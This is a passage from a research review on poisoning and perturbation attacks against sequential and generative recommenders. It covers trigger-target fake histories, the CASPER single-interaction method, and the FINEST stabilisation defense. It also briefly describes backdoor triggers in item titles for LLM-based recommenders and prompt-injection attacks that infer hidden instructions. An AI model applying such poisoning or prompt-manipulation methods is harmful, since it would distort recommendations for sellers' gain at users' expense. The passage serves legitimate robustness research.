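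Both models did much worse when they had seen only the reverse transition. This suggests that an attack that places the target before the trigger would be weaker, though it might still have some effect. But the two groups contain different test cases, and transitions that appeared in training may be easier to predict for other reasons, so order may not explain the whole difference.

Ding and colleagues attribute TIGER's weakness on seen transitions to shared tokens. They compare two fractions:

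φ = C(a → b) / C(a → any item)

ψ = C(prefix of a → prefix of b) / C(prefix of a → any prefix)

C counts transitions in the training data, and a prefix is one or more tokens at the start of an item's ID. TIGER performed worst relative to SASRec when φ was high and ψ was low, because it spread its predictions over many items with the same prefix.

A false link between unrelated products could easily have this pattern. Suppose a caliper has 100 real transitions to other items, and the items that share its first token have 2,000 in total. None of these transitions leads to a clamp or any other item with the clamp's first token. Ten fake accounts then each add one transition from the caliper to the clamp. This makes φ 10/110, or 9.1%, while ψ for the first token is 10/2,010, or 0.5%. Semantic IDs could therefore make the false link harder to learn.

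In a more controlled test, Ding and colleagues varied the size of TIGER's codebooks while keeping the model size fixed and using the same training budget for each ID length. Smaller codebooks make more items share tokens. On average, they lowered accuracy by 7.6% on transitions seen in training and raised it by 10.2% on cases that required the model to combine or reverse known transitions. A poisoning experiment with the same design could show whether shared tokens weaken a planted link between trigger and target or spread it to similar items.

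Researchers could test whether the attack depends on sequential training by giving AlignPoison's fake histories to SASRec and an item-similarity model, then comparing the two on the same histories ending in the trigger. The average Amazon user in these experiments has only about six interactions, so the trigger would be a large part of the input even for a model that ignores order. Putting the target before the trigger in the fake histories would make no difference to the item-similarity model. If this change greatly reduced the lift for SASRec and the generative recommender, it would show that they had learned the transition from trigger to target. Generative recommenders that use masked diffusion to fill in an ID's tokens could help test whether left-to-right generation matters.

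### Attacks through item text and prompts

Few attacks on semantic-ID recommenders have been published, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues call the subject under-explored. Attacks on recommenders that read item descriptions or written instructions are more common, but many of them exploit the text rather than the order of items in a user's history.

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) also uses a trigger, but it is a short piece of text in an item's title, whereas AlignPoison's is an item the user has already seen. Fake training examples teach the model to recommend any item whose title contains the trigger text, whatever the user's history. *CheatAgent*, a 2024 attack, adds text to a language model's prompt to make its recommendations worse.

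Some attacks combine several methods. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that first infers the recommender's hidden instructions, then rewrites the target's description and adds fake histories. *VenomRec* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) changes item images and text together. Changing descriptions or images could also work against a static recommender that uses them.

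Item text could also affect a semantic-ID recommender, because the IDs are often computed from item descriptions. Li found that alternative descriptions of the same items changed 38.4% of the exact IDs, even though the text encoder ranked the right item first in 99.57% of cases. A seller who rewrote a description might therefore move a product to a different branch of the catalogue the next time the operator computed the IDs. This can't happen in AlignPoison's experiments, which keep the descriptions and IDs fixed.

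## Changing one interaction in the training data

Poisoning attacks add hundreds or thousands of false interactions. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh et al. (2022) altered only one interaction in the training data and retrained the recommender. They reported that every user's ranked list changed, even for users with no connection to that interaction. They tested only sequential models, so their results alone can't show whether next-item training causes this sensitivity.

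### Comparing two rankings

Each test used two training runs with the same random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and every other random choice. The first run used the original data, and the second used the same data with one interaction deleted, replaced or inserted, so any difference between the trained models came from that change. Each model ranked the whole catalogue for every test case, and Oh and colleagues averaged the similarity of the two rankings across test cases. They call this average Rank List Sensitivity, although a higher value means a more stable model.

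Their main measure of similarity is rank-biased overlap, or RBO. It takes the share of items that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages those shares:

RBO(A, B) = (1 − p) Σ_{d=1}^{N} p^{d−1} · |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

A_d and B_d are the first d items of each list, N is the size of the catalogue, and p controls how much the top of the list counts. For example, if one list runs tent, stove, boots, lantern and the other runs stove, tent, boots, lantern, the shares are 0, 1, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the lists would score 0.75. Identical lists score 1.

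Oh and colleagues put the score for two randomly shuffled lists at about 0.5, but the value of p they recommend, 0.9, would give about 0.002 for a catalogue of 5,597 items. Weighting every depth of the list equally would give 0.5, because the top tenths of two random lists share a tenth of their items on average, and the top halves share half. If the published scores use nearly equal weights, they mostly measure the order of thousands of items that no user sees.

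*Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* addresses another problem with rank-biased overlap, which affects short lists. With p at 0.9, two identical top-20 lists score only 0.88 because the sum stops at rank 20, so the study divides by the highest possible score. This correction makes almost no difference for a ranking of thousands of items.

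### How CASPER chooses an interaction

Oh and colleagues also looked for the interaction whose change would disturb the rankings most. Retraining the model once for every interaction would take far too long, so their method, CASPER, uses a graph that links each interaction to the next one by the same user and the next one on the same item. CASPER then picks the interaction with the most descendants, meaning later interactions reachable by following the links.

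Suppose three customers of the outdoor shop make six purchases:

| Order | Purchase | Next by the same customer | Next of the same product | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana buys a kettle | 5 | None | 1 |
| 2 | Ben buys a tent | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Cara buys a tent | 6 | None | 1 |
| 4 | Ben buys a stove | None | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | Ana buys a stove | None | None | 0 |
| 6 | Cara buys a lantern | None | None | 0 |

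Ben's tent leads to his stove and to Cara's tent. His stove leads to Ana's stove, and Cara's tent leads to her lantern. CASPER would therefore change Ben's tent (purchase 2), even though Ana bought her kettle earlier. The method needs the training data and the maximum history length the model reads, but not the model's parameters.

### One deletion from the Foursquare data

The most detailed results come from Foursquare, a dataset of 192,602 visits to 5,597 places by 2,106 users. Oh and colleagues trained on the first 90% of each user's visits. They tested four models: an LSTM, a type of recurrent network; TiSASRec; JODIE, which uses recurrent networks to update user and item vectors; and LatentCross, a recurrent model that also uses context such as the time between interactions. The table shows the RBO after one deletion.

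| Deleted interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| A random user's first | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| A random user's last | 0.776 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.961 |
| CASPER's choice | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |

For LatentCross, the choice of interaction made a large difference. Replacing the item in CASPER's chosen interaction with the least popular item in the catalogue lowered the overlap further, to 0.519. That is close to the score for a random shuffle, even though only one of more than 170,000 interactions changed.

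Random deletion barely changed accuracy. Across the four models, the hit rate at ten changed by at most 0.003, and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the true next item, changed by less than 0.001. These figures don't cover CASPER's changes, so they don't show whether LatentCross was still as accurate after its rankings changed so much.

### Does the change cascade through training?

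Oh and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. The first is that a change to one interaction cascades through training. Models such as LatentCross process the training data in time-ordered batches. A changed interaction alters the parameters after its own batch, which alters the update from the next batch, and so on. Changing an early interaction therefore affects more updates than changing a late one.

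The cascade explanation fits LatentCross and, more weakly, JODIE, but not the LSTM or TiSASRec. The LSTM scored about 0.78 whichever interaction Oh and colleagues deleted, so deleting an interaction mattered much more than which one was deleted. TiSASRec was less stable after the deletion of a last interaction than a first one, the opposite of what would be expected from a cascade. Oh and colleagues note that these two models use only the 50 latest items in a history, which limits the cascade. They also acknowledge that CASPER may select interactions poorly for models whose batches don't follow time order.

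The number of later updates can't fully explain the LatentCross result either. Training made up to 50 passes through the data. Over 50 passes, a change in the last batch of the first pass precedes about 98% as many updates as a change in the first batch. Early changes might have more effect because a model's parameters usually move most at the start of training, and because early items are inputs to more training predictions than late ones.

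If the cascade comes from batch order, it could affect a static model too. CASPER's graph describes matrix factorisation quite well. Training on Ben's tent changes Ben's vector and the tent's vector, which directly affects the next update for Ben and the next update for the tent. These are the two links in the graph. In a neural sequential model, however, a change to the shared weights can affect every later update, including those the graph doesn't link to it.

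Researchers could therefore train both LatentCross and matrix factorisation on time-ordered and shuffled batches. If deleting a user's first interaction mattered more than deleting a later one only with time-ordered batches, and did so in both models, batch order would be the cause. If it still mattered more for LatentCross with shuffled batches, a better explanation would be that the model uses early items in more predictions.

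A later study, *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), gives some evidence on masked-item training. It deleted 0.1% of the training interactions instead of one. For BERT4Rec, deletions chosen by CASPER did no more damage than random ones. The RBO was 0.754 in both cases on the music dataset LastFM, and 0.796 with CASPER against 0.795 with random deletion on Foursquare. For the LSTM, CASPER did more damage, with an RBO of 0.700 against 0.769 for random deletion on LastFM, and 0.646 against 0.710 on Foursquare. The LSTM result would fit the idea that early items matter more in next-item training, but TiSASRec also predicts next items, and on Foursquare CASPER disturbed it slightly less than random deletion did.

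The second explanation is that the loss in next-item training rewards a high rank for the true next item but doesn't directly set the order of the others, so small changes in the parameters can rearrange them. This is also true of static models. For any one customer, BPR, for example, never compares two items that the customer hasn't bought, and a shop would choose its recommendations from those items.

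### Training twice on the same data

Fixing the seed ensures that any difference in the recommendation lists comes from the changed interaction. It doesn't show that the interaction was important, because even a tiny change could send training down a different path, much as a new seed would. To tell whether the interaction itself mattered, researchers need to compare this difference with how much the lists change when only the seed changes.

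*Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* compared two training seeds for SASRec and GRU4Rec. Accuracy usually differed by less than 1%, but the recommendations differed a lot. On check-ins from New York, GRU4Rec's two top-20 lists had a Jaccard score of 0.083, so they shared only about three items.

Static models have the same problem. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained three kinds of matrix factorisation ten times on the same data, changing only the starting vectors. The table compares the Jaccard scores from the two studies, which are for top-ten lists in the static models and top-20 lists in the sequential ones.

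| Model | Type | MovieLens-1M | Lowest score on any dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR matrix factorisation | Static | 0.78 | 0.28 (BookCrossing) |
| Funk matrix factorisation | Static | 0.60 | 0.05 (BookCrossing) |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | Static | 0.60 | 0.23 (BookCrossing) |
| SASRec | Sequential | 0.57 | 0.27 (Foursquare Tokyo) |
| GRU4Rec | Sequential | 0.35 | 0.08 (Foursquare New York) |

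On MovieLens-1M, the static models were more stable, though SASRec came close to two of them. The comparison is rough because the studies filtered the data differently, and Gabbolini and colleagues tuned their models while the other study used default settings. Even so, matrix factorisation can produce very different lists without any next-item training.

Gabbolini and colleagues found that unpopular items had the least stable vectors. Training updates these vectors less often, so they keep more of their random starting values. When each vector also drew on the vectors of similar items, the Jaccard score for BPR matrix factorisation rose from 0.28 to 0.52 on BookCrossing and from 0.78 to 0.95 on MovieLens-1M.

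Some methods have no random start. In the earlier counting example, 60 of 100 transitions from item A led to B. Deleting one of those 60 lowers B's probability from 60% to 59.6% and changes nothing for people whose last item isn't A. This Markov chain uses order and predicts the next item, but a single deletion can't change everyone's list. Among static methods, *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) found a nearest-neighbour method more stable than two factorisation models, although it measured stability by accuracy rather than by comparing lists.

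*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) tested both a static model, matrix factorisation, and a sequential one, a recurrent recommender. It paired each user with another user acting as an adversary and measured the instability of the first user's recommendations. Some of the scores for matrix factorisation clustered around 1, the unstable end of the scale, but the recurrent recommender showed no such cluster. The two models differ in many ways, but the result does not support the idea that sequential models are always less stable.

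### Removing items from the start, middle or end

The 2022 study found that deleting a user's first interaction disturbed LatentCross more than deleting the last. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* found the opposite when it removed ten items from every user's training history and kept the seed fixed. The table shows two of its experiments and, for comparison, the result of training on the complete data with a new seed.

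| Change | SASRec on MovieLens-1M, NDCG@20 | SASRec, Jaccard score | GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York, NDCG@20 | GRU4Rec, Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed only | 0.5% difference | 0.569 | 0.1% difference | 0.083 |
| Ten items from the start | −0.07% | 0.368 | −0.94% | 0.075 |
| Ten items from the middle | −0.73% | 0.356 | −0.44% | 0.074 |
| Ten items from the end | −56.0% | 0.106 | −7.39% | 0.062 |

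These results don't really contradict the 2022 study. Removing ten items from every MovieLens-1M user deletes about 60,000 interactions. When the removed items come from the end of each user's history, the model also loses the examples closest in time to the choices it has to predict. Its accuracy drops sharply, so the new lists reflect a loss of useful information. After one random deletion, accuracy stays the same, and the model has probably learned a different ranking that works equally well.

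For GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York, nearly all of the change in the recommendation lists could be ordinary training instability. Changing only the random seed gave a Jaccard score of 0.083, and removing ten items from the start of every history gave 0.075. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, removing items changed the lists clearly more than a new seed did, even when accuracy was unaffected.

### FINEST

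FINEST is a method for making a trained sequential recommender more stable. It first saves the model's ranked list for every training example as a reference. It then continues training for 50 passes. In each pass, it picks 1% of the interactions at random and deletes them, replaces their items, or inserts new interactions before them. The model trains on the usual next-item loss plus a penalty for departing from the reference lists. The penalty is almost the same as the loss that Yue and colleagues used to copy a recommender. One part preserves the order of the top K items. The other keeps them above the next K items in the reference list, where the earlier loss used random items:

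Σ_{k=1}^{K} max(0, s_{k+K} − s_k + λ₂)

Here s_k is the model's current score for the k-th item in the reference list, and λ₂ is a margin. In effect, FINEST trains the recommender to copy its own earlier lists.

The table shows the Jaccard score of the top-ten lists after deleting 0.1% of the training interactions, without FINEST and then with it.

| Dataset | Deleted interactions | TiSASRec | BERT4Rec | LSTM |
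|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | Random | 0.275 → 0.659 | 0.316 → 0.482 | 0.269 → 0.590 |
| LastFM | CASPER | 0.200 → 0.519 | 0.316 → 0.476 | 0.172 → 0.335 |
| Foursquare | Random | 0.273 → 0.651 | 0.354 → 0.508 | 0.168 → 0.412 |
| Foursquare | CASPER | 0.284 → 0.650 | 0.357 → 0.506 | 0.114 → 0.217 |

After random deletion on LastFM, TiSASRec kept about four of its ten recommended items without FINEST and about eight with it. Accuracy also rose slightly with FINEST for all three models. BERT4Rec's hit rate at ten, for example, went from 0.318 to 0.343.

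These scores also show that RBO can be a poor measure of change at the top of a list. On Foursquare, the LSTM had an RBO of 0.646 after CASPER's deletions, but its Jaccard score was only 0.114, or about two shared items out of ten.

Most of the benefit comes from the reference lists. For BERT4Rec on LastFM, FINEST raised the Jaccard score after CASPER's deletions from 0.316 to 0.476. The score was 0.435 without the simulated changes and 0.366 without the ranking penalty. The penalty needs only a ranked list, so it should also work for matrix factorisation. Oh and colleagues suggest applying it once per user there, but they left tests on non-sequential models to future work.

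FINEST could also preserve the effects of an attack. If an operator saves the reference lists after fake accounts have promoted a target, the penalty will help keep the target highly ranked.

### Instability does not give an attacker control

Changing everyone's recommendations doesn't necessarily promote a chosen item. If one deletion replaced every Foursquare user's list with ten random places, a chosen target would appear in about 0.18% of the lists, or for about four of the 2,106 users. By comparison, DDSP, the attack that promotes a target alongside preferred items, put its target in 4.3% of top-ten lists on Amazon Beauty.

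Betello also found that adding fake users to MovieLens-100K changed many individual recommendation lists but did not push them towards the items the fake users had interacted with. Popular items made up 5.73% of the top-20 recommendations originally, 5.68% after he added fake users who favoured popular items, and 5.45% after he added ones who favoured unpopular items. A coordinated attack on one item might have been more effective.

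An attacker could try many small changes on a surrogate model and choose one that happened to promote the target. But if the target's rise depended on one training path, it would probably disappear when the operator retrained with a different seed. The attacker also can't easily exploit the early interactions that disturb LatentCross most, because a new fake click is added at the end of a user's history. Inserting an interaction at the end of the training history changed the recommendations much less (RBO 0.964) than inserting one at the start (RBO 0.740).

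Instability can still harm users. Oh and colleagues found that the users who received the least accurate recommendations also received the least stable ones. They argue that instability matters in areas such as healthcare, where two equally accurate models might recommend different treatments to the same patient.

Variation between training runs makes attacks harder to measure. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) trained the generative recommender TIGER seven times on MovieLens-1M without any attack, and the hit rate at ten ranged from 0.284 to 0.305. A small rise in a target item's exposure after a single retraining could come from the same kind of variation. Researchers could check by retraining several times each with and without the fake accounts and comparing how often the target appears.
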